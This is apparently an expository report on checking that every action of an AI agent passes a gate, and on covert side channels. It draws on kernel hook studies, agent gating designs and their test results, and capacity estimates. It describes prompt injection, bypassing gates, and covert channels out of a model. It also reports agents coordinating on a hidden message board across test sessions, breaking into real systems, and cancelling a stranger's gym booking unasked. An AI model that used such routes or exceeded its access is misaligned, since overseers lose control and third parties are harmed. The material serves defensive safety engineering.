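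An inventory that covers only the running system may also be too narrow. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA to AI and found potential sources of harm in development as well as in operation. If the model helped write the gate's code, for example, the path began during development.

### Missing checks in the Linux kernel

Some of the most detailed evidence on how inventories fail comes from ordinary software, where analysts could read every line of the system they were checking. The Linux Security Modules framework adds hooks to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. At each hook, the kernel calls a security program that decides whether an operation may go ahead. Skilled programmers placed the hooks by hand, deep inside the kernel's code instead of at its single outer entrance. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook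 Placement*, set out to verify that the hooks provided complete mediation.

Zhang and colleagues worked backward from the operations that needed protection. They took a list of important data types, such as files, network sockets and running tasks, and counted reading or changing an object of these types as a controlled operation. They labelled each object "unchecked" where the code introduced it. Any function that performed a controlled operation on an object passed to it required that object to be "checked", and only a hook could change the label. CQUAL, which analyses source code without running it, followed the objects from function to function and reported an error wherever an unchecked object could reach a function that required a checked one. There were far too many labels to add by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler and wrote scripts to insert them.

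The analysis of four parts of the kernel reported 524 errors, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that touch a protected object only for housekeeping, such as counting how many programs are using it. Zhang and colleagues identified these functions by hand, and excluding them left 126. A search that covers every route through the code still needs a person to decide which results matter, and that person can dismiss a real gap.

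Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors into three groups. In the first, the kernel checked one variable and then used another that normally referred to the same object. They showed that an attacker could exploit one such case to get approval for one file and act on another, and the Linux developers fixed it. In the second, the kernel used a protected object without any check. For example, a program that had mapped a file into its memory could keep reading it after losing permission. In the third, the kernel started operations by itself, and these did not pass through the checks on users' requests. The shop's billing program is similar because it pays refunds on its own schedule without anyone proposing them.

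Zhang and colleagues describe the method's limitations. It ignored global variables, which made up less than 2 per cent of the controlled objects, and it could miss an error when the code took an object from inside a larger record. It also took the list of important data types as given, so if a type had been missing from the list, the omission would not have been apparent from any of the 524 errors.

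In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002), the same team also studied the kernel while it was running, recording each controlled operation and the checks the kernel had made. They assumed most hooks were in the right place, so an operation with unusual checks probably indicated a mistake. They found an old version of one system call, kept for compatibility, that had no check although the current version did. They also found several ways to change the setting that determines which process receives signals about a file, and only some included the proper check.

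Each study could find things the other would tend to miss. A recording covers only code that runs, and one of the standard benchmarks Edwards and colleagues used ran only about 20 per cent of the kernel. Ordinary programs would also be unlikely to swap files between a check and its use, so a recording of them would not reveal that flaw. But static analysis has difficulty working out which check an operation needs, and the recordings helped supply that information.

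Both studies found the missing check on reads of mapped files. The developers left it out and decided that nobody should map a file into memory if it needs a check on every read. The path stayed in the code, and its safety depended on people following that rule. Other problems took much longer to settle. In August 2024, 22 years after the studies, *[PATCH] fs, security* (2024) proposed to fix inconsistencies in the hook for the same file-signal setting.

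The Linux analysis used the complete source code and a precise definition of a controlled operation. An AI deployment usually includes people and other companies' services, and no compiler can trace what they do with a model's output. An inventory of the deployment's paths will therefore probably be less complete than the one for Linux.

### From 123 paths to 59

A published count of an AI system's paths shows how uncertain such counts can be. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. The gate runs in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox, so they cannot alter the gate or leave it out, as they could if it were part of their own program.

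The paper's first version claimed 123 paths, all mediated. The July 2026 revision withdraws that claim. Son rebuilt the harness, the test program that lists and checks the paths, and it now lists 59.

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | No verdict needed | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
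| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The six ungated paths reach real resources, including calls that store data and send messages. Son plans to gate them later and for now claims complete mediation only for the functions and the tools. The ten paths that need no verdict either return read-only information about the system or touch no protected resource. A reviewer should still look at them, because a query that can't violate a claim about changing files may still violate one about confidentiality.

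Without those ten, the gate covers 43 of 49 paths, or 88 per cent. An agent needs only one open path, so that figure means little here, though it would be respectable in many kinds of testing. The "100 per cent mediated" in the first version didn't mean much either. Both percentages count only the listed paths, and they could be just as high if half the paths were missing from the list.

Son built the operating system, the gate and the harness that counts the paths, so a path Son overlooked when designing the gate could easily be missing from the count too. The revision is still more useful than the original claim because it names the open paths, so someone else can check them.

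Son also says what the argument leaves out:

- flaws in the Anima OS kernel itself, and tampering with the hardware;
- leaks through the timing of tool calls or the size of their arguments;
- a maliciously trained model in the gate, which uses a language model to judge requests;
- changes to what a request refers to between the check and its use, when agents run at the same time;
- agents that collude through shared memory.

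The argument also assumes that the compiler that confines the agents is correct, although compilers of this kind have had security flaws. All 59 paths are direct calls from an agent to the system, so the list leaves out paths that run through a person who reads the agent's output or a program that uses it later. These limits are reasonable for a paper about a gate, but a safety case for a deployment would have to address each of them.

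### Estimating how many paths are missing

Comparing two separate inventories can give a rough estimate of how many paths are missing from both. The method comes from ecology, where biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. They then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose one team lists 40 paths and another, which has not seen that list, finds 35. They compare notes and find 28 paths on both lists. The second team thus found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70 per cent. If it also found 70 per cent of all the paths, and that came to 35, there must be about 50 in total. In symbols, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the two lists and *m* for the overlap, the estimate is

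*n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50.

Together the teams know of 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 paths, so about 3 of the estimated 50 are missing. Chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 2. The teams also have to agree beforehand on what counts as one path. If one team lists "writes to the shared folder" once and the other lists each file separately, the overlap between their lists can't be used to estimate how many paths are missing.

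The calculation assumes that the second team is just as likely to find a path that the first team missed as one that it found. This is rarely true of paths in a computer system, because both teams tend to find the obvious paths and miss the obscure ones. Suppose the system has 70 paths, of which 50 are ordinary and 20 are ones that neither team would think of. The first team finds 80 per cent of the ordinary paths and the second finds 70 per cent, which gives the same 40, 35 and 28 as before. The estimate is still 50, but the teams have missed 23 paths instead of 3.

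The size of the error depends on how far the teams' weaknesses coincide. Let *N* be the true number of paths, *p* and *q* the average chances that the first and second team find a path, and *c* the covariance between those chances across all the paths. For a large number of paths, the estimate comes out close to

*N* × *pq* / (*pq* + *c*).

If the paths that are hard for one team to find are also hard for the other, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. If each team is good at finding what the other misses, *c* is negative and the estimate is too high. Two teams using the same method, diagram and training are likely to produce an estimate that is too low. If one team works forward and the other backward, the estimate might instead be too high, which is the safer error for a safety case. A low estimate doesn't prove that only three paths remain, so a safety case should treat it as a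 reason to keep looking in new places.

Teams that rely on the same language model for ideas can end up with the same blind spots. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest scenarios and warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and found hazards in the tools themselves. For instance, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. If the model under review can edit the documents that the analysts work from, the inventory of paths is itself on a path from that model.

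A path can be missing from everyone's list, as happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, when AI agents turned a shared software-installation service into a message board. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, and they all had permission to use the service. According to Lu and Bengio, the agents discovered as early as May that they could leave notes there for agents in other test sessions. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An OpenAI team noticed some of the communication in late May but did not understand its significance. The messages disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the service in July for another reason, but the agents soon started a new board.

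Two teams listing what each agent could reach might both have written only "installs software" beside this service, and their agreement would have made the inventory look more complete. Rushby's comparison of who can write to each store with who can read it would have shown an arrow from every agent to every other, but only if the access list recorded everything the service made possible, not just the uses OpenAI intended.

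## Removing the model's direct power to act

An inventory of paths gets shorter when the model's process can only make proposals. If the model at the online shop held the payment key, it could move money in every way the payment service offers, and each way would need its own check. If only the executor holds the key, all of those paths run through the executor, where one gate can cover them. The paths through the complaint labels and the warehouse stay open because they don't depend on the model holding a key.

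Engineers call this technique privilege separation. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, handles network traffic in a process with few privileges and leaves authentication to a second process with more. An attacker who takes over the first process gains little. *Parallax* applies the same division to AI agents and assumes that an attacker may control the model.

### Taking away access and credentials

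OpenParallax, the working version of that design, runs the agent and its tools as separate processes. The agent's process holds the conversation and calls the language model. It cannot access files or run commands. It has two network connections, one to the company that runs the model and one to the engine, a process that contains the gate and the executor.

One wrong setting can defeat this kind of confinement. Lu and Bengio describe cybersecurity tests in which agents broke into the real systems of three organisations after a configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet. OpenParallax checks for such errors by testing its own confinement every time it starts. Before any user types anything, the agent's process tries to write a file on the host machine, read a known file, open a forbidden network connection and reach the engine by an improper route. If any attempt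 succeeds, the system does not start. This is better evidence of confinement than a configuration file, but it covers only four routes, and if somebody loosens a setting after launch, the probes will not detect it until the next one.

Most designs leave the connection to the model's provider open. *Kairos* treats it as internal to the agent and assumes the provider does not collude with an attacker. A developer can drop that assumption by running the model inside the confined machine. Otherwise, a safety case about confidential data has to list the connection as a residual path.

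Credentials need the same treatment as network access, because a process with a password can often act from anywhere. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run, gives the example of a calendar tool with administrator rights over a company's whole online workspace. Anyone who hijacks the agent can read the company's e-mail through the calendar tool. Errico proposes issuing a narrow credential for each action. He and Yu's system does this with short-lived credentials that each cover only the approved operation.

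Some credentials have to last longer, such as the key with which an agent proves its identity to other agents. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, keep such keys in a trusted local service that provides signatures when the agent's code requests them but never lets the code read the key. They also require that the agent have no other way to reach the same resources, such as a forgotten password in a settings file or a direct connection to a database. A single leftover credential makes the mediation incomplete, however well the service guards the others.

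### Approving one exact action

Once the model has to ask, the executor must do what the gate approved and nothing else. Suppose the shop's gate approves a refund of £40 on order 1182. If the approval says only "refund approved", a faulty program between the gate and the executor could attach it to a refund of £400, or use it twice. The gate can prevent this by signing a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole action. Let *a* be the action with all its details, *n* a serial number, *t* an expiry time and H the fingerprint function. The approval then carries

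*d* = H(*a*, *n*, *t*).

Before performing an action *a*′, the executor computes H(*a*′, *n*, *t*). It proceeds only if the result equals *d*, the gate's signature is valid, nobody has used *n* before and *t* has not passed. Changing one digit of the amount produces a different fingerprint, so the executor rejects the action.

Human approval needs the same care. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests or showed reviewers something other than the action that ran. The text on the reviewer's screen should therefore come from *a* itself, not from the model's description of it.

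The structured proposals in He and Yu's system also restrict what a model can ask for. The model cannot submit a command or a script, and it cannot name a real server, because it works only with placeholders. He and Yu require that the model's view carry no information about the servers' identities, which they write as

*I*(*S*<sub>id</sub>; *Ŝ*) = 0,

where *S*<sub>id</sub> stands for the identifying details, *Ŝ* for what the model receives and *I* for the information one gives about the other. This is a condition of their proof, and they report no measurement of it. It may be hard to meet, since the model's view preserves the pattern of connections between servers. If a company has only one database with forty programs attached, the pattern alone identifies it.

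An approval can also go out of date. While the shop's refund waits for a reviewer, the customer may phone and get her money back from a member of staff. The pending refund still matches what the gate approved, but it would now pay her twice. The executor should therefore recheck the facts behind the approval immediately before acting. Ideally, the recheck and the refund happen in one indivisible step, so that the payment service rejects the refund if the order has changed since the gate checked it.

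He and Yu's log contains what such a recheck would need, because each entry includes a fingerprint of the system's state at the time of the decision. They instead use the log to reconstruct decisions afterwards. All 7,500 legitimate actions in their test ran, and replaying the log reproduced every one. This shows that the log is complete enough for an audit, but not that the servers were still in the recorded state when the actions ran. The servers were also simulated. The proof assumes that the recorded state holds everything needed to judge an action, which is a strong assumption for a busy network.

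Even a current approval of an exact action may not determine its effect. The OpenParallax gate approves a command that runs a script without examining what the script does, and *Parallax* lists this among its limitations. Zou and colleagues address this by limiting what the script can access. Before each tool runs, their system works out which files and network addresses the tool may use and installs that list in the operating system's kernel. The list also applies to any process the tool starts, and the system pauses any process that violates it.

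### What a gate does when part of it fails

If the gate crashes, the executor should have nothing to execute. Errico's specification forbids any mode that skips the policy check, and it requires that a refused or postponed action have no effect on its target. It is less strict about gates inside the agent's own software, where it makes behaviour on failure configurable and only recommends refusal. A reviewer should check the actual setting rather than rely on a statement that the product conforms.

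The gate in OpenParallax shows how a design that refuses on errors can still lose some of its protection. It has four tiers:

1. Fixed rules allow or refuse an action by its type and target.
2. A pattern matcher with 37 rules and a small trained classifier examine the action independently, and either can block it.
3. A second language model judges doubtful cases. It receives the action but none of the conversation, which gives an attacker less text with which to influence it.
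4. A person decides what remains. If nobody answers within five minutes, the gate refuses.

An error in any tier blocks the action. But if the classifier's files are missing when the system starts, the gate gives one warning and runs without the classifier. The third tier has a daily budget, by default 100 calls, so that an attacker cannot run up unlimited costs. When the budget runs out, the gate relies on the first two tiers, which *Parallax* describes as safe on their own. Its results give reason to doubt this, because about a quarter of the attacks in a breakdown of 280 blocked attacks got past both tiers. The fixed rules stopped 43, the second tier 163, the language model 73 and a person 1.

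Those 280 attacks were harmful tool calls that the test program sent straight to the gate, as if an attacker already controlled the model. This was sensible because three language models had refused every harmful request in earlier runs, with or without the gate, so testing through them could not have measured the gate's effect. In its default setting, the gate blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. In its strictest setting, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions, mostly because the classifier had learned from examples of malicious text and mistook ordinary e-mails and files for attacks.

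These figures probably overstate how well the gate works. The first round of testing exposed gaps, which the developer closed with new rules and 17 new patterns before reporting the results, so the gate was partly tuned to the attacks in the test. Fifty legitimate actions is also a small sample. A gate that wrongly blocks 5.8 per cent of legitimate actions would still block none in a sample of 50 about one time in twenty. Like He and Yu's test, this one began at the gate, so the start-up probes are the main evidence that the agent's process has no other way to reach the host.

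OpenParallax's engine also labels sensitive data when a tool reads it, so that the gate can block a later request to send it out. Before changing or deleting a file, the engine saves a copy. The user can then undo mistakes on her own machine, but not actions such as sending an e-mail.

Refusing commands is also risky in some settings. At the water plant, a gate that refuses every command leaves the last dose in place, and that dose may be wrong for the water now arriving. The plant needs a safe fallback that does not depend on the model, and that fallback needs its own entry in the inventory.

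### Where the gate can sit

The easiest place to put a check is the model's instructions, where a developer can write that the model must not do certain things. *Kairos* reports that this helps little against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a standard set of such attacks, 47.0 per cent succeeded against an agent with no defence. The rate was 44.6 per cent when the user's task was repeated after each piece of untrusted text, and 49.2 per cent when untrusted text was marked as data. Instructions may change how a model behaves on average, but they can't guarantee that it will follow them.

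Errico describes four positions outside the model's instructions, and recommends a check at the tools themselves where the first four are unavailable or incomplete.

| Position of the gate | What it covers | What it leaves open | What it has to judge by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Calls through code that contains the check | Code without the check, and tools added later | The user's request, the conversation and the full action |
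| A protocol gateway | Calls to tools that use the protocol | Direct web requests, database connections, files and shell commands | The full action, and the user's request if the agent's software passes it on |
| The kernel | Every system call by the monitored processes | Processes outside the monitored group | File paths and network addresses |
| A hook in a vendor's service | Whatever the vendor routes through the hook | Whatever the vendor leaves out | Whatever the vendor supplies |
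| The service that performs the action | Every request to that service | Effects through other services | Its own records, but not the user's intentions |

A check that runs in the agent's own process has the most information but the least control over the agent. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that a developer can add with two lines of code. It modifies the software libraries through which an agent calls a language model, and works with 14 agent frameworks. When the model outputs a tool call, the modified library sends it to a gate, which searches it for 22 attack patterns and applies the developer's policies. In a test, the gate blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 legitimate calls. But Yuan and colleagues state that it does not stop calls that bypass the modified library, so a safety case would need separate evidence that no calls do so.

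A protocol gateway sits on the network between the agent and its tools. If the network blocks every other connection, the agent's code cannot avoid the gateway, and the block is much easier to verify than the code's behaviour. However, the gateway only controls actions sent through the protocol, so an agent that can also run shell commands on its own machine can delete a file there without going through the gateway.

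A check in the kernel is the hardest to avoid, because a program needs the kernel to open a file or a network connection. But the check has little information about what is being sent. It can detect that a process is connecting to the company's mail server, but it can't distinguish a sales report from a customer list, especially if the connection is encrypted. Errico therefore rules that a kernel check alone cannot meet the specification, and recommends it as a second layer behind a gate that has more information. This second layer can stop only what it can detect, so it will let through a harmful e-mail that gets past the first gate and goes out through the permitted mail server. Running a gate in the kernel doesn't guarantee full coverage either, since Son's gate ran in a kernel and still left six system calls ungated.

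The vendor's hook is for companies that rent an agent and control neither its code nor the machine it runs on. Errico requires the vendor to call the customer's gate before each tool has any effect, and to wait for the answer. The customer then controls the policy but has to trust the vendor to mediate the agent's actions. A customer who writes a safety case for such an agent has to state the vendor's mediation as an assumption or get evidence of it from the vendor.

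Errico rates how well each position resists bypass, from "medium" for the agent's own process to "very high" for the kernel. The ratings are reasoned judgements about types of design, not measurements of any product.

Zou and colleagues combine checks at several positions. In their design, an agent reaches language models, tools and stored data through three adapters, with kernel checks behind the tool adapter. They call the result "scoped complete mediation", meaning that the claim covers only those three kinds of resource. They support the design with a security analysis instead of an experiment, and the analysis depends on attackers being unable to bypass the adapters.

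### Holding effects until someone can judge them

Suppose an agent preparing a software project finds a web guide with instructions to install a small helper program. Many legitimate projects need such programs, so a gate might allow the installation. The harm becomes apparent only after installation, if the program tries to send a private key to a stranger.

The *Kairos* monitor can wait. The whole agent, with its tools and any scripts it writes, runs inside a small virtual machine that has its own kernel. The machine has three exits: the user's working folder, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task and reads the reply. A tool call and a home-made script both reach the monitor as file operations and network requests, so nobody has to keep a list of tools complete. The monitor treats each outgoing effect in one of three ways:

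- It refuses the effect if one of the operator's rules forbids it.
- It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, match values from a trusted source, and if the destination is cleared to receive the data.
- It holds everything else.

When the monitor holds a change to a file, it stores the change in a separate layer, which the agent can use as if the change were real. When it holds a request that would change something elsewhere, it gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer to continue, the monitor has to allow or refuse the request before it goes out. For everything else, a second language model or a human reviewer later examines what the agent did next, and releases or refuses the held effects. In the example, the helper program's attempt to send the key would be part of that evidence, and the installation would never reach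 the user's folder. If the second model fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the held effects.

The design guarantees that every effect passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that no refused effect becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold for any agent, including a hostile one, provided the virtual machine has no exits besides the monitored ones and the provider's connection, the host and the monitor work correctly, and the provider is honest. *Kairos* does not consider escape from the virtual machine or covert channels. It also leaves out harm done by the agent's reply to the user, so a report like the one the water plant's operator reads would pass without review.

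On 629 attacks from AgentDojo, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. With no attack present, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of its tasks with the monitor and 82.7 per cent without it. When the monitor refused every effect it would otherwise have held, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of its tasks. Holding effects instead of refusing them therefore roughly doubled task completion without measurably weakening security, although each configuration ran only once.

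The results were worse on harder tests. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1 per cent of open-ended tasks with the monitor and 55.5 per cent without it, because later steps often depended on effects that the monitor was still holding. An attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds succeeded in 8.8 per cent of attacks, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. That attacker could observe only whether each attempt worked, and one who knew how the second model judges would probably succeed more often.

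The researchers ran the virtual machine's actual boundary to measure its speed, but they did not run these attacks through it. The benchmarks simulate their tools in software, so the researchers wrote an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event for the monitor. The adapter also supplied the tool's name and arguments, which a real boundary would not. The success rates are therefore evidence of how well the monitor judges events under fairly favourable conditions, while the three guarantees depend on how the virtual machine is built.

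### The service at the far end

*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes a case from Australia that no gate on the user's side would have handled easily. An employee of an AI company asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to get him a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list.

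Lu and Bengio report that the user was fourth on the list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The booking service did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was entitled to cancel it. The agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the customer at the front of the list, which moved its user up to third. The user, who had not asked it to remove anyone, immediately told it to reverse the change, but it could not restore the reservation.

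A kernel check could have inspected only an encrypted connection to the gym, which is where the user had sent the agent. A gateway or a check in the agent's process might have received the whole request, but a request to cancel a reservation doesn't necessarily show whose reservation it is. The gym's records contain that information, so the gym's service is the natural place for the check. Complete mediation requires a check there because identifying a customer at login does not determine which reservations he may cancel.

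Lu and Bengio add that the agent could call operations that the gym's normal screens did not offer. A human customer would probably never have found the flaw. Many services may have unintentionally relied on customers using only the buttons on the screen, and an agent that explores the underlying software removes that protection.

A check at the service gives the gym what Ciliberto and colleagues call custody of the reservation, but it can't replace the gate on the user's side. If the agent had mistakenly cancelled its own user's booking, even a perfectly secure service would have accepted the request, because the user was entitled to make it.

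The developer of an agent usually can't repair another company's software, and a gate can limit what goes into a tool but not what the tool does with it. Errico therefore counts tools as only partly trusted. The developer can still narrow the requests the executor can make. For example, an executor might offer the model a "cancel my booking" action with no field for a reservation number, and look up the user's booking itself. The model then can't specify anyone else's reservation, even if the gym's service would accept it. Somebody has to write such an action for each service. For services without one, the safety case depends on an assumption about software that the safety case's author has never examined.

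### What coverage costs

The published tests allow a rough comparison of the designs' drawbacks, but the success rates can't be ranked because the tests used different attacks.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on legitimate work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0 of 48 | 6 of 500 calls flagged | 8.3 ms per call |
| He and Yu | 0 of 2,500 | 0 of 7,500 proposals refused | 12.4 ms per proposal |
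| *Parallax*, default | 3 of 280 | 0 of 50 actions blocked | Under 1 ms to about 2 s, depending on the tier |
| *Parallax*, strictest | 0 of 280 | 18 of 50 actions blocked | Not reported separately |
| *Kairos* on AgentDojo | 2.7% of 629 | 85.1% of tasks completed, against 82.7% undefended | About 2 ms per file operation and 1 ms per request, plus the second model's time |

Delay is the smallest of these drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues estimate that a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a check that adds a few milliseconds makes no practical difference. Checks that use a model are slower. The classifier in OpenParallax typically takes 1.9 seconds, mostly because of how the program loads it. In the *Kairos* tests, the second model increased the amount of text processed by 18 per cent in normal use and 34 per cent under attack. Human review takes minutes, and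 the number of reviewers limits how much an agent can do.

Refusing legitimate work is more serious. *Kairos* compares its monitor with CaMeL, which makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Only 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed just 38.0 per cent of its ordinary tasks. Users who lose that much work may switch the protection off, as *Parallax* warns, or build a way around it. People add paths like the shop's web page for urgent refunds when a gate is slow or refuses too much, so an inventory drawn up before the gate went into service would not include them.

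The third drawback is a larger trusted computing base, which is harder to verify. OpenParallax is a single 80-megabyte program. Its trusted engine contains the gate, the tools for running commands and controlling a web browser, the agent's memory and a web server. A serious flaw in any of these might let an attacker bypass the gate. The *Kairos* monitor doesn't depend on the agent's tools being trustworthy, but it decrypts all of the agent's web traffic to inspect it. The component that decrypts the traffic can read every password the agent sends, and the safety case has to cover that component too.

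Wider coverage generally means more trusted code. Each framework that Yuan and colleagues support needs its own modification, which someone has to revise when the framework changes. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their trusted base is not small even though it has only three adapters, because it also includes the local service that holds the keys, the remote registry that certifies agents and part of the host's kernel. They also require a new adapter for any new kind of capability, so if the shop later gives its agent a telephone line, someone has to build and verify a fourth adapter before the first call.

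## Side channels: finding them and limiting what they can carry

The load on a server and the time a reply takes can both carry information out of a model, but developers don't build adapters for them because, unlike a telephone line, they aren't readily recognised as outputs. Security engineers have studied such channels since the 1970s. They rarely claim that a system has none, and usually try to limit how much information the known ones can carry.

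### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs a program owned by someone else on his own confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to that owner. If the program makes a calculation error, the customer has the wrong answer as evidence, but he will generally notice nothing if it leaks his data.

Some of the leaks that Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. Less obviously, the bill that the owner receives for each use of the program can reveal something about the data, and so can the program's effect on the computer's speed, which other programs can measure. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because its purpose is to carry information, and kept the word "covert" for channels like the computer's speed.

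Later usage is broader. The US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, divide covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location and another reads it, directly or indirectly. The software-installation service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board fits this description. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource, and another observes the change in response time. Gligor (1993) keeps the two types in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* but sees no fundamental theoretical difference between them. The distinction still matters in practice because some proofs cover storage channels but not timing channels.

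Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. This is impractical, since even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He therefore allowed calls to other confined programs and to a trusted operating system, which must then block every channel. That requires a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. Looking for faults will not produce the list either, because, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

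### Who could receive the signal

A side channel leads to a protected effect only if some receiver can read the signal and act on it. Gligor describes a channel as a shared variable, the operations that can change it, and those that can view it. A safety case about effects must also cover what the receiver can do after viewing the variable.

A side channel can work even if the receiver isn't conspiring with the model. Suppose the online shop runs its model on rented servers, and a small program rents another server whenever the load is high. When the model does more computing, the load rises, the program rents a server, and the shop pays for it. If the shop claims that no output of the model moves money without review, that claim is false.

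Starting from the receivers makes the search much shorter. Almost everything in a computer responds to load, so a list of everything the model can influence would be impractically long. But the analyst who worked backward from the bank account already has a list of the programs and people who can take money out. She checks what each of them can observe that the model can change. She can set aside a channel that reaches only a display screen, as long as nobody who reads the screen can make a payment or pass the information to someone who can.

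Gligor points out that covert channels matter as much for controlling effects as for protecting secrets, though they are usually discussed as a threat to secrets. In one of his examples, hidden code in a company's payment program receives signals from a user with no authority over payments. That user can then make the company issue cheques for questionable reasons.

The shortcut doesn't work for confidentiality. If the effect to be prevented is the disclosure of customers' addresses, the harm is done once an outsider reads the signal, so every outside observer counts as a receiver. A case that covers both payments and addresses therefore needs a separate list of receivers for each.

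### Listing shared resources

The standard way to search for channels is the shared resource matrix, which Kemmerer proposed in 1983. In outline, the analyst works through five steps:

1. She lists the operations that programs can request and the shared resources that these operations involve, such as disk space or a queue.
2. For each resource, she records who can change it and who can observe it.
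3. She adds indirect observers. If a monitoring program copies the server load to a status page, everyone who reads the page can observe the load.
4. She discards a channel if the policy authorises it, if the observer learns nothing useful, or if the sender and the receiver are the same process. What remains is a list of potential channels.
5. She works out whether anyone could really use each potential channel.

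Part of the matrix for the shop might look like this, with a column added for the receiver's power to act.

| What the model can change | Who can observe it | What the observer can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund proposals | The gate | Approve a refund | Authorised |
| The model's own working memory | The model | Make proposals | Same process |
| Server load | The program that rents servers | Spend money | Potential channel |
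| Length of the queue at the gate | Support staff | Enter urgent refunds | Potential channel |
| Free disk space | The billing program | Pay refunds | Potential channel, unless disk space never affects what it pays |

The result depends on how much the analyst knows about the system. Gligor compares two analyses of three variables in a version of Unix, one based on the manuals and the other on the source code. The analysis based on the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Analysing source code is more thorough but takes much longer, and one method needed two programmer-years for a single operating system. Automated tools also raise many false alarms. One tool reported 68 suspicious flows in the SCOMP system, of which 14 caused covert channels. Another reported 117 in a program of about twenty lines, and only one was real.

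Gligor also warns that formal specifications tend to omit code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging because it is considered irrelevant to security. Such code can still contain variables that act as channels. AI deployments often record a lot about their own performance, so these records are a sensible place to look for side channels.

A company that rents its servers usually cannot inspect the software that runs them, but it can reduce what it shares. If the shop moves the billing program to a separate machine that the model's processes cannot use, it can remove the disk-space row from the matrix without analysing it.

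### Estimating capacity

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information without error, in bits per second. If a receiver can reliably distinguish *N* values once every *T* seconds, the capacity is

*C* = log₂ *N* / *T*.

Suppose the shop's model takes up to a minute to reply to a customer, and an outsider can time each reply to the nearest second. With 60 possible times, each reply can carry log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, through its timing alone, which is about 5,900 bits a day at 1,000 replies a day. If the shop releases replies only at 20, 40 or 60 seconds, each carries at most 1.6 bits. Releasing every reply at exactly 60 seconds makes every customer wait a full minute, but the timing then carries nothing, provided the model always finishes by then.

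Noise reduces capacity. If the receiver can distinguish only two values and misreads a fraction *p* of them at random, the capacity falls to

*C* = (1 − H(*p*)) / *T*, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

An error rate of 11 per cent roughly halves the capacity, but the capacity reaches zero only at 50 per cent, when the receiver could do as well by guessing. Lampson made the same point about a program's effect on the computer's speed. Any nonzero effect can carry information reliably, though the rate may be very low.

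Capacities also add up. Ten channels that each carry 0.9 bits per second can together carry 9, and a thousand copies of a model with one bit per second each can carry 1,000. A limit therefore has to apply to the whole deployment, because limiting each channel or copy does little to restrict the total.

### Removing, slowing or auditing a channel

The surest remedy is to stop sharing the resource or to give each program a fixed part of it, but this isn't always possible. Gligor calls some channels fundamental, meaning that they exist as long as programs share processors, memory or other hardware. A change of design can remove the others, but this can be impractical if existing software depends on the feature that causes the channel.

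The developer can slow down a channel she can't remove by adding delays or noise, though this usually reduces performance. Lampson proposed a stricter principle called masking, under which the customer determines in advance what the program puts into each channel. The customer can determine the bill in advance if the owner publishes a formula for it, and the operating system can control the program's speed by holding it to a fixed pace. Releasing every reply after exactly a minute is a form of masking.

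Restricting the form of an output also limits how much information it can carry. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry only "a few bits or tens of bits". If the shop's model must choose one of 16 codes as the reason for a refund, the code carries at most 4 bits. A free-text reason of 1,000 characters could carry up to 8,000 bits at 8 bits per character, far more than most timing channels would carry in the same exchange. Spending months slowing a timing channel between the model and a program would make little sense if the program also receives the model's free text.

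The remaining option is auditing, which means recording a channel's use and investigating anything suspicious. Auditing can only detect the use of channels that somebody has already found. It may deter misuse or limit the damage, but like rollback it happens after the action, so it can't replace prior approval.

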